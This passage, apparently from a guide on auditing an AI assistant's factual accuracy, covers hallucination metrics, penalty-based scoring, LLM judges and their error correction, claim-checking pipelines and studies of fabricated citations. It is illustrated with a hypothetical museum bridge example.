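The third measure is the easiest to misread. Its denominator leaves out the correct answers, so it is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right. Two invented models show how the measures behave on 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 15 |
| Abstentions | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 45% |
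| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 42% | 25% |
| Hallucination rate | 89% | 27% |
| Net score | 15 | 30 |

Model A is more accurate, but model B has the better net score and gives far fewer false answers. Model A's hallucination rate of 89% is how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one, not the share of all its answers that are false.

Current results show the same split between knowledge and caution. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. It fails to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate must be about 57% (12/21). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest, at 8%. Larger models generally have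 more factual knowledge, so a model this small probably achieves that rate by abstaining on most questions.

The hallucination rate can get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. If it then learns the answer to one of those 9, its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%), although it gives no more false answers than before. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its overall index of model ability, so this model would lose slightly more from its higher hallucination rate than it would gain from its higher accuracy.

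A different problem with the net score is that a model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original 2025 results. Only three models scored above zero then, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. The rise to 67 in about a year is large, but the two scores come from different sets of questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between models, and the test now has 3,000. Most models' scores fell as a result, although the models hadn't changed. The museum would see the same effect if it replaced its easy questions between two audits, so it should keep a fixed set of questions for comparisons over time.

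### Penalties that the model knows about

The net score treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right answer is good. That may suit trivia but is too lenient for medicine. A more general score gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong one. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q)L points from answering. This is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). Calling that threshold t and solving for L gives

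L = t/(1 − t)

An auditor who wants answers only when they are more than 75% likely to be right should therefore set L at 3. A threshold of 50% gives L = 1, which is the net score, and 90% gives L = 9. Model A beats model B only when L is below 0.4, so the museum can choose between them by deciding whether a false answer does at least 40% as much harm as a right answer does good.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that the model can decide when to guess. They tested this on SimpleQA with the same four models they used to test the two-answer check, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. The table gives average scores out of 100, with and without the check. "Penalty" means L = 1.

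| Model | Two-answer check | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 71 | 43 | 71 | 46 |
| | yes | 61 | 52 | 73 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | no | 49 | 5 | 50 | 18 |
| | yes | 42 | 28 | 51 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | no | 49 | 2 | 49 | 22 |
| | yes | 36 | 21 | 51 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 37 | 7 | 46 | 14 |
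| | yes | 34 | 14 | 47 | 17 |

The check lowers accuracy when the rule is unstated, but it raises every score when the rule is stated. Kalai and colleagues conclude that stating the rule would encourage developers to adopt such safeguards.

The comparison without a penalty is weaker than it looks because the researchers changed the check. They had told the models never to abstain, so the check had each model pick the better of its two answers, and the gains were only one or two points. The table also shows that a penalty favors the check even when nobody tells the model about the penalty. Grok 4's score, for example, rises from 2 to 21.

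The benefit of stating the rule is clearest in the rows without the check. Telling the model about the penalty raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, so both could evidently be more cautious than they were by default. But they were still too confident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so always replying "I don't know" would have scored higher.

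The researchers acknowledge that users rarely mention a penalty when they ask a question. An audit of the museum's assistant should therefore use visitors' own wording and apply the penalty afterwards. If the museum wants a more cautious assistant, it can put the penalty rule in the assistant's hidden instructions and test that version too.

### Who judges the answers

Monperrus was judging claims about his own life, which he knew better than most auditors know their subjects. Most audits need people who can check claims against references, which may take weeks for 400 claims. Many auditors therefore use a language model as the judge, at least for a first pass.

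A judge of either kind needs written rules for borderline cases, and these rules are hard to get right. The instructions that Jackson and colleagues gave their model judge count "100.2 million" as correct when the key is "100 million", but a later example gives only partial credit for "28.1 million" when the key is 28. A third example marks "1.5" as incorrect when the key is "1.5.0", while describing it as correct but incomplete. The auditor can find such conflicts by having two people label the same 50 claims separately and discussing every disagreement.

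Jackson and colleagues compared several models' verdicts with people's verdicts before choosing their judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people more closely than GPT-5 did, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it judges. Kalai and colleagues note that model judges sometimes accept wrong answers to mathematics problems when the answers are long.

Monperrus gave five model judges a biography and a list of the false statements found across all the biographies, and asked them to identify which ones appeared in the text. Measured against Monperrus's own verdicts, their F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had made four errors in its own biography of Monperrus, so a good list evidently allowed it to recognize errors it might otherwise have made. But the task was mostly matching, and a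 judge working from such a list can't find errors that aren't on it. GPT-5.4 did far worse when the Japanese newspaper researchers asked it to find errors without any sources.

The rate at which a judge agrees with people is a misleading measure of its quality. If only 9.3% of claims are false, a useless judge that accepts every claim will agree with people 91% of the time. Sensitivity, the share of false claims that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of true claims that it accepts, are more informative. Their sum minus 1 is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth.

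J can vary greatly with the subject and with the model that wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured J for two judges on answers to exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, written by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3's answers | J for Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
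| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma 3's biology answers were barely better than chance. These were exam questions with known answers, and judges with good references may do much better. But auditors can't rely on a judge's results in one subject to show that it is accurate in another.

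Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge favoring answers from its own family of models. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models from different developers for some of its other tests. A panel doesn't protect against mistakes that all three models share, and they might all accept a widely repeated falsehood such as the steel bridge story.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

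Suppose the auditor collects 80 answers with five claims each, and a model judge flags 48 of the 400 claims, or 12%. People have checked a sample of the judge's verdicts and found a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The 12% mixes real errors with false alarms. If r is the true error rate, then

flagged share = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for r gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

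r = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimated error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.07/0.75, which is 9.3%. That means about 37 of the 400 claims are false. The judge catches 30 of them, misses 7, and wrongly flags 18 true claims. More than a third of its flags are false alarms, even though it correctly passes 95% of true claims, because true claims far outnumber false ones.

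*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for model judges. It treats a correct answer as the "positive" result, so anyone using its formulas to estimate an error rate has to swap sensitivity and specificity. The paper also shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With this judge, the uncorrected error rate is too high when fewer than 20% of claims are false and too low when more than 20% are. Uncorrected results therefore understate the difference between good and bad systems.

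The correction still works if a new batch of answers contains more or fewer errors than the human-checked sample, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler's results show how risky it is to assume this when the model changes. Suppose the museum switches to a new model with the same true error rate of 9.3%, but its smoother style lowers the judge's specificity to 0.90. The judge now flags 16.5% of claims. Correcting this with the old sensitivity and specificity gives 15.4%, and the museum would wrongly conclude that the new model is much worse.

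In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a shared correction of this kind ranked the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. In simulations with a poor judge and a large difference in J between models, it gave worse results than no correction. The auditor should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each model, and should publish J for each model. If the values clearly differ, the models need separate corrections.

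### How many answers are enough

The estimate would be uncertain even with a perfect judge, because a different set of 80 questions would produce a different number of errors. For 400 independent claims, the usual 95% margin on the flagged share is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/400), or 3.2 percentage points. The correction divides by J, so the margin must also be divided by J, which increases it to 4.2 points.

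But claims in the same answer aren't independent. A model that has one fact about Marsh wrong is more likely to have others wrong too, so five claims from one answer tell the auditor less than five claims from separate answers. A within-answer correlation measures this. It is 0 if claims in the same answer are no more alike than claims in different answers, and 1 if each answer is entirely right or entirely wrong. With m claims per answer and a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth only as much as

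number of claims / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent claims. For ρ = 0.2, the 400 claims are worth 400/1.8, or about 222. The margin rises to about 5.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6% to 15%. Asking 400 questions and checking one random claim from each answer would be more precise than checking all five claims in 80 answers, though it would take more work to collect the answers.

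That margin is right only if the auditor knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. In practice, the auditor estimates them from a limited number of human verdicts. If people checked 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the formula given by Lee and colleagues widens the margin to about 7.8 points. Checking 168 true claims and 32 false ones would reduce it to 7.2 points. Estimating specificity precisely matters more here because most claims are true, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects many claims. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten claims of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

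The auditor should consider whether the model judge is worth using. Combining 200 human verdicts with 400 automated ones gives a margin of 7.2 points. If people checked 200 claims from 40 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be only about 5.4 points. Even with J = 0.75, correcting the judge's mistakes loses more precision than its extra verdicts add.

A method called PPI++ avoids much of this loss. It starts with the error rate people found in their sample, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rate in the full set and its flag rate in that sample. The fraction is small when the judge is poor, so the estimate stays close to the human one. In Fiedler's simulations, the method remained reliable across the whole range of judge quality. It requires human verdicts on answers from the model under test, but the museum would need those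 anyway.

The museum can use the same arithmetic to plan a test. Suppose it expects an error rate of about 10% and wants a margin of 3 points. With careful human judges, five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer, it needs about 690 claims, or 139 answers. With the model judge it needs nearly 1,500 claims, or 299 answers, even if it knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Halving the margin requires four times as many claims. To decide whether a new version is better than the old one, the auditor should put the same questions to both, so that differences in question difficulty cancel out.

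If the auditor finds no errors, the formula for the margin gives zero, which is wrong. The auditor can instead use the rule of three: if n independent checks find no errors, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This works because a system with error rate r passes n checks in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n.

If an auditor checks 80 answers and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3.8%. For a museum with 10,000 conversations a year, that could mean more than 300 faulty answers. To establish a rate below 1%, the auditor needs about 300 answers with no detected errors, or 375 if the judge catches only 80% of errors.

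## Checking claims and citations against references

Before counting errors, an auditor must check every claim against a source. The usual procedure for long answers dates from 2023, when Min and colleagues introduced FActScore. Their program splits a model-written biography into short claims, checks each one against Wikipedia and reports the share that is supported. In 2024, Wei and colleagues' SAFE extended the method to other subjects by using Google Search. Later pipelines changed individual steps but kept most of the sequence. An auditor can also follow it by hand, splitting the answer into claims, restoring missing context, dropping claims that nobody can check, finding evidence, judging each remaining claim and totaling the results.

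Suppose the museum's assistant wrote: "Elin Marsh, born on 4 March 1851, designed the bridge, which opened in 1887. It was the country's first steel bridge. My source is a history of the bridge published in 1962."

### Splitting the answer

The first sentence contains three claims. The designer and the opening year are right but the birth date is wrong, so a judge who labels whole sentences has to reject two true claims along with the false one.

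Splitting too finely causes the opposite problem. A program might divide the second sentence into "it was a bridge", "it was made of steel" and "it was the country's first steel bridge". The answer now has seven claims instead of five, and its error rate falls from 60% to 43% even though its text is the same. A careless split can also produce "it was the country's first bridge", a claim the assistant never made.

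These faults are common in practice. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, checked SAFE's output for one 19-sentence answer and found 39 problems among 57 claims. Some claims were too vague to check, such as "There are two types of knowledge." Others repeated each other, and a few valid claims were missing. One answer is a tiny sample, but the main cause they identify would affect any long text. SAFE splits one sentence at a time, so it can't detect when a closing summary repeats the introduction. Their own pipeline, also called FaStfact, reads many sentences at once, and its claim count was closest to the human count when it read at least 28 sentences together.

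Correcting a total for the judge's known mistakes doesn't fix errors in how the text was split into claims, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity only measure how accurately it judges the claims it is given.

### Restoring context

A judge who sees only the sentence "It was the country's first steel bridge" can't check it. Someone has to replace "it" and "the country" with the names of the bridge and the country. Names can also be ambiguous. If a different Elin Marsh was born on 4 March 1851, a judge who doesn't know which one the assistant meant could mark claim 4 as right.

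But each detail added to a claim can itself be false. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a biography that describes Quentin Tarantino as a leading director of 1930s cinema. The biography's sentence contains the true claim "He was a director", but adding context turns it into the false claim "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The museum's auditor would make the same mistake by expanding claim 2 to "Elin Marsh, born on 4 March 1851, designed the bridge", and would then count the wrong birth date as two errors.

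Wanner and colleagues' remedy, DnDScore, gives the judge both versions of each claim but has it rate only the short one. They compared it with FActScore on a fixed set of biographies written by 12 language models, varying how the claims were split and given context. With short claims alone, FActScore rated 33% as supported. Adding context to each claim after the split raised this to 46%. DnDScore gave the highest figure, 62%, when the program added context before splitting. Because the figures vary this much, two factuality scores are comparable only if the same program, with the same settings, prepared the claims. The comparison doesn't show which figure is closest to the truth.

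### Dropping what nobody can check

Answers often contain advice, opinions, examples and jokes. FActScore and SAFE extract claims from these too, so a model can lose points for a simile. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) give an example in which SAFE extracted the claim that the plant pigment betacyanin is like a superhero cape. Their pipeline, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the times, places and other details needed to identify it. It reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns during extraction instead of in a separate step. It found about two checkable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

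Three people compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. The test favored VeriScore in two ways. The raters had to choose the list with the least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. To save time and money, the researchers also left out SAFE's relevance check, which is supposed to remove claims not worth checking. SAFE might have done somewhat better with that check, although it also removes valid claims.

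An auditor can drop too many statements from the tally. "The bridge is well worth a visit" is an opinion and can be left out. "Marsh privately disliked the finished bridge" is a factual claim, so it stays in the tally, marked as undecided. Leaving it out would make the answer look better sourced than it is.

### Finding evidence

FActScore relies on Wikipedia, which works for well-known people, but a local engineer may have no article. Web search covers more, but the check also depends on how much of each result the judge can read. VeriScore uses each claim as a search query and gives the judge the title, link and snippet of up to ten results. Wan and colleagues found that such snippets average about 24 words, while the full pages average about 7,050. FaStfact therefore downloads the pages and gives the judge the passages that best match the claim.

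Using a claim as the search query is risky when the claim is a popular error. Suppose a model says that a town's bridge, opened in 1887, was the first steel bridge. A search for "first steel bridge" plus the town's name will mostly find pages that repeat the story. The evidence against it is a list of steel bridges that opened before 1887, which may not mention the town. For any claim that something was first, largest or only, the auditor should search for a counterexample as well as for confirmation.

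Here is how the museum's answer might fare under a quick web search and a thorough check:

| Claim | Quick search | Verdict | Thorough check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened in 1887 | Council website agrees | Right | Council minutes agree | Right |
| 2. Marsh designed it | Council website agrees | Right | Signed drawings agree | Right |
| 3. First steel bridge | Guidebooks agree | Right | An engineering register lists an earlier one | Wrong |
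| 4. Marsh's birth date | Nothing | Undecided | The one source with the date gives another day | Wrong |
| 5. History from 1962 | Nothing | Undecided | No entry in any relevant catalog | Wrong |

The quick search finds support for three of the five claims and contradicts none, although three are false.

### Judging each claim

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a claim is false, but many pipelines treat such claims as false. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from model answers using search results. The results supported 176 claims (55%) and contradicted only 9 (3%). For the other 135, the results were inconclusive, usually because none addressed some part of the claim or the connection between its parts. For example, one page might confirm that Marsh designed bridges and another that a particular bridge opened in 1887, without either connecting Marsh to that bridge.

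Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive cases into one "unsupported" category. The share of unsupported claims is a reasonable way to rank models on the same questions, but it isn't an error rate. On these claims, "45% unsupported" is consistent with an error rate anywhere from 3% to 45%, or higher if some of the search results that supported a claim were wrong. FaStfact's judge labels "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence" separately, so readers can see the distinction in the individual verdicts, but the final score merges them again.

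The judge may also answer from memory. FaStfact does this on purpose to save money. While extracting a claim, the model also labels it from its own knowledge. If the label is definite and the model gave it a high enough probability, the pipeline accepts it without searching. This probably works well for the boiling point of water, but it is a poor way to catch the steel bridge story. A model that has read the story many times may confidently label it as supported, and the pipeline would then skip the search for the claims that most need outside evidence.

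An auditor can guard against verdicts from memory by requiring the judge to copy out the passage that settles each claim, and by recording "undecided" when there is no such passage. A simple test is to swap the evidence for an unrelated page. If the judge still marks the claim as right, it was relying on memory.

People also find these judgments hard. Song and colleagues had three annotators label the same 50 claims, and all three agreed on 82% of them.

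### Totaling the results

The simplest total is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of other checkable claims, then

P = S / (S + N)

A model can get high precision by saying very little. Wei and colleagues therefore added a measure of recall, which compares S with K, the number of supported facts that a full answer should contain:

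R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K combines the two:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is zero when no claims are supported. Suppose an answer contains 50 claims, the evidence supports 40 of them, and K is 64. Precision is 40/50, or 0.80, recall is 40/64, or 0.625, and F1@K is 0.70. If the model writes twice as much at the same precision, with 80 of 100 claims supported, recall reaches its maximum of 1 and F1@K rises to 0.89. The second answer scores much higher even though it contains 20 false or unsupported claims instead of 10.

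The result also depends on the choice of K. Song and colleagues set it at the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested on that kind of prompt. Adding a few models that make many claims could therefore raise K and lower the other models' scores. The museum's answer, with two supported claims out of five, scores 0.40 if K is 5 and 0.06 if K is 64. For short replies in a chat window, precision and a separate count of omissions are easier to interpret.

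Wan and colleagues replaced K with K′, the number of checkable claims that people found in each particular answer, and changed recall to

R = 2 / (1 + e^(γ|S − K′|))

where γ is a scaling constant. Recall is 1 when S equals K′ and falls as S moves away from it in either direction, so a pipeline gains nothing by extracting the same fact twice. Because K′ includes false claims, each false claim lowers both precision and recall.

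### How closely pipelines match people

Wan and colleagues used that score to compare five pipelines, all using the same underlying model, with human labels on 400 long answers. The answers' true score, based on the human labels, was 0.792.

| Pipeline | Score | Gap from human score | Average gap in number of claims | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 0.012 | 3.4 | 5,615 |
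| VeriScore | 0.899 | 0.107 | 7.3 | 22,848 |
| ExpertQA (FActScore's method with Google Search) | 0.919 | 0.127 | 21.3 | 7,893 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 0.168 | 14.3 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 0.195 | 9.1 | 4,480 |

All four older pipelines overstated the answers' accuracy. Using more tokens didn't reliably help, since SAFE used nearly nine times as many as FaStfact and had the second-largest overstatement. FacTool used the fewest tokens and was the least accurate.

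FaStfact's gap of 0.012 understates its errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. It scored 0.677 on biographies, where the human score was 0.522, and 0.774 on a set of open-ended questions and essays, where the human score was 0.889. The average size of the gap across the five sources of questions was about 0.07. The labels may also favor FaStfact. The researchers report how many of its claims people removed, added, revised or left alone, which suggests that the annotators started from FaStfact's lists of claims. People who edit a list tend to keep more of it than they would have written themselves.

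The biographies matter most for the museum because they are closest to questions about Elin Marsh. FaStfact's detailed verdicts matched the human ones only 69% of the time on biographies, compared with 95% on questions written by experts in their fields. A museum that relied on the overall figure would overestimate the pipeline's reliability on biographies, where it performed worst.

These pipelines use fixed steps, with a separate instruction for each. Stronger models allow a simpler design in which one model does both the splitting and the judging, as Claude did in Chakrabarti's study of long answers. This avoids some mechanical faults, such as splitting each sentence in isolation, but the results still need to be compared with human verdicts on the museum's own kind of question.

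### Errors in the answer key

Comparisons like these assume that the human labels are right. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examines benchmarks for fact-checking models and finds ambiguous and mislabeled items even after unverifiable statements were removed. Rereading every item was impractical, so the researchers used models to check whether the fact-checking models' reasoning covered every important part of the statement and whether each step followed. Human annotators then decided whether the fact-checking model had made a mistake or the item itself was open to dispute.

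Wrong labels in other language-model benchmarks have similar origins. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), the most common source is the way developers build the test. They may plant an error in a text and automatically label the result "wrong", or mark an answer as correct because it has the required format. Other wrong labels are copied from an older benchmark, sometimes into many new versions of the same item. Some items have no single best answer. MMLU-Pro, which Fiedler used to test model judges, is one of the benchmarks with faulty answer keys, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may have been errors in the key.

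The museum's key will also contain mistakes, especially if someone compiled it from the same guidebooks that repeat the steel bridge story. The auditor can find some of them by rechecking every disagreement between the judge and the key. This won't catch cases where both are wrong in the same way, so the auditor should also check a random sample of the agreements against better sources.

### Checking whether a cited work exists

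Checking a citation means checking whether the work exists, whether the author, title, date and other details are right, and whether the work contains what the answer attributes to it. In an article on court filings, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), Sobel, Liu and Park group the first two checks under "referential validity" and call the third "propositional validity". A citation has referential validity if it leads the reader to a real authority, even if it contains a typing error.

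Claim 5 is hard to check because it names no title or author. The auditor should first look for any history of the bridge published in 1962, or in the years around it in case the date is wrong. The search should cover the national library's catalog, the regional libraries and the town's local-history collection, by subject as well as by title. The auditor should also record which searches ran properly. If the regional catalog was offline that day, it should be recorded as "not checked" rather than "not found".

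In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any work. After a reader's question, İlter rechecked the results and withdrew the figure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words after them, and had labeled the garbled identifiers as invented. None of the 939 citations it rejected was invented. At least 652 were real works, correctly cited, and 208 matched no reference and were probably fragments of tables and captions.

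For the new audit, İlter read the authors' original files, which list each reference cleanly, and recorded failed lookups separately from completed searches. He found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first program had extracted no citations. One person made the judgments behind the new figure, with help from Claude, and no second person checked them independently. Counting all four unresolved references as fabricated would raise the rate only to 0.19%.

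Nine of the 13 invented references attached a real work's subject to the wrong authors and an altered title or place of publication. İlter calls these chimeric references. One cited a well-known paper called "Self-Refine" with its correct identifier but an invented list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to its title. A program that only checks whether the identifier leads to a real paper would have accepted it. Comparing authors flagged only two of the nine, because in most cases the program couldn't use the altered title to find the real paper and its authors.

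An auditor needs a rule for distinguishing real works cited with wrong details from fabricated ones. İlter counted a reference as a real work with wrong details if it clearly pointed to one work and changed only the title or a name. References that combined parts into a publication that doesn't exist counted as fabricated. Suppose a visitor presses the museum's assistant for details and gets a plausible book title, an author and the year 1962, while the local library holds a vaguely similar 1974 pamphlet on the bridge by somebody else. By İlter's rule, the assistant's book counts as fabricated.

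### Automatic citation checkers

Several free programs now look up references in scholarly databases. Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, using 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 by hand and found problems with the other 33, ranging from wrong details to works they couldn't trace. The last column gives Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), calculated from the paper's counts.

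| Program | Problems found, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 0.48 |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 0.46 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 0.46 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 0.26 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | −0.02 |

HalRef's flags were no better than chance, possibly in part because it was built for papers in one conference's format. RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. That may be tolerable in a document where a third of the references are faulty. But İlter's survey papers contain 9,012 references, 13 of them invented, and at the same rates RefChecker would flag about 4,600.

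Three documents are too few to predict how these programs would do on others, and clean source files should reduce the false alarms. But other audits also found that most flagged references were real or couldn't be proved false. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a manual check of 464 suspicious references in computing education papers, which used a deliberately strict standard and confirmed 30 as invented.

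The databases also index scholarly work, so they are the wrong place to look for a local history from 1962. A librarian would be more useful than any of the five programs for checking claim 5.

### How common invented references are

The largest audits cover scientific papers. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in large databases. Some titles always fail to match because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before chatbots were widely used. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, the main archive for physics and computer science preprints, and 0.21% on bioRxiv, the biology equivalent. It was 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law, and 0.27% in PubMed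 Central, an archive of published medical papers. Extending the trend to the end of the year gave about 147,000 invented references for 2025.

This design is less prone to İlter's mistake, because an extraction fault that stays constant over the years cancels out. It can't identify which references are invented, and a rise in citations to poorly indexed sources would look like a rise in invented ones.

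Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes a stricter approach, which Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported in a letter to *The Lancet*. They checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and counted one as fabricated only if it failed their automatic filters and appeared in none of four databases. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

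Both teams found that fabricated references rose steeply from mid-2024, but their estimated rates differ widely. In late 2025, Topaz's team found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, or a twentieth of the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive. Much of the difference is probably because Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which invented papers often lack. The team also estimated how many of its detections were correct, but not how many fabricated references it missed, so its figure is best read as a minimum.

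Counting affected papers instead of references gives higher percentages. The 13 invented references İlter found were 0.14% of all references, but they appeared in four of the 50 survey papers, or 8%. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports invented references in about 300 of 17,842 papers (1.7%) from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.

None of these audits proves that a model wrote a particular reference. Topaz's team names deliberate fraud as another possible cause. But the timing points to chatbots, and Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of language models.

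Peer review removes few invented references. When Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85% of the invented references were still there. Other articles have already repeated some of the fabricated references that Topaz's team found, according to the University of Eastern Finland's news article on the audit. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so an invented title that others had copied could have passed their test. A catalog entry with a shelf mark or a copy of the book would establish that the museum's 1962 history exists, but a website's citation of it would not.

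Court filings are harder to interpret. Sobel and colleagues examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found that about 6% of the citations were defective in every year, with no visible increase after chatbots arrived. Lawyers' chatbots could still be inventing some citations. If invented citations made up 0.2% of all citations, they would raise the defect rate from 6% to 6.2%, and ordinary variation could hide that increase.

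The best-known count, Damien Charlotin's database, has the opposite limitation. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it lists 2,334 cases involving invented material. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes mainly to better models. But the database tracks court decisions, so it includes a case only if someone noticed the problem and a judge wrote about it. It also doesn't give the total number of citations, which is needed to calculate an error rate.

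All these figures are probably too low for the museum, because they describe references that survived whatever checking the authors did, mixed with many that people found themselves. Museum visitors see the assistant's references before anyone has checked them, so tests of raw model output are a closer match. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of the free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than the early GPT-4o models. Newer models may do better. The rate is similar to the 6% of citations in court filings that are defective, but many of those still lead a reader to the right case.

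### Checking whether the work says it

Finding the work settles only whether it exists. Liu and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, sorted the citation errors in real court filings into five types. They then planted errors of each type in excerpts from briefs written before chatbots were common, and added some examples that a model had written. OpenAI's GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web repeatedly, caught these shares:

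| Error | Caught |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The reference leads to a different case from the one named | 97.1% |
| The quotation doesn't match the case's wording | 82.6% |
| The case doesn't support the point | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

Overall, the agent caught 82.8% of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than the same model without the searches. These figures don't measure how often it flagged correct citations. Most of the errors were planted, so the agent may do worse on real ones. But it also found more than ten real errors that lawyers had missed, including a volume number printed as 216 instead of 276.

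Badly wrong citations are easier to catch than slightly wrong ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* replaced the cited case with a different one and asked 14 models whether the citation still supported the point. The models caught 93% to 100% of the swaps. A random replacement is likely to concern another subject, so it is easier to spot than a relevant case that says slightly less than the lawyer claims. In the museum example, the harder problem would be a real book that calls the bridge "one of the first" in steel but is cited as proof that it was the first.

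The agent scored low on page numbers because free legal databases often leave out the official ones, so it had nothing to check them against. An auditor has the same problem with a real book held only in a distant reading room. A catalog entry can confirm the title, author and date, but the auditor has to mark a claim about what the book says "undecided" until someone has read the cited page.

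## Testing answers for consistency

An auditor who has no reference for a claim can ask the model the same question again and compare the answers. A model that is guessing Elin Marsh's birthday will probably give a different date next time, while a model that has learned the date should keep giving it. Consistency tests use this difference to find doubtful claims, but they can't show that a claim is true, because a model can also repeat a false answer.

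An auditor can get answers to compare in four ways:

- Resampling means putting the same question to the same model several times with random sampling on.
- Rewording means asking the same thing in different words.
- Repeating over time means asking again days or weeks later.
- Asking another model means putting the question to a system from a different developer.

### Comparing resampled answers

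SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests a single answer by putting the same question to the model several more times. It compares each sentence of the answer the user saw with each new answer and scores how far the new answers disagree with that sentence. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to make the comparison: counting shared words, measuring similarity of meaning, or estimating the probability that one text contradicts the other.

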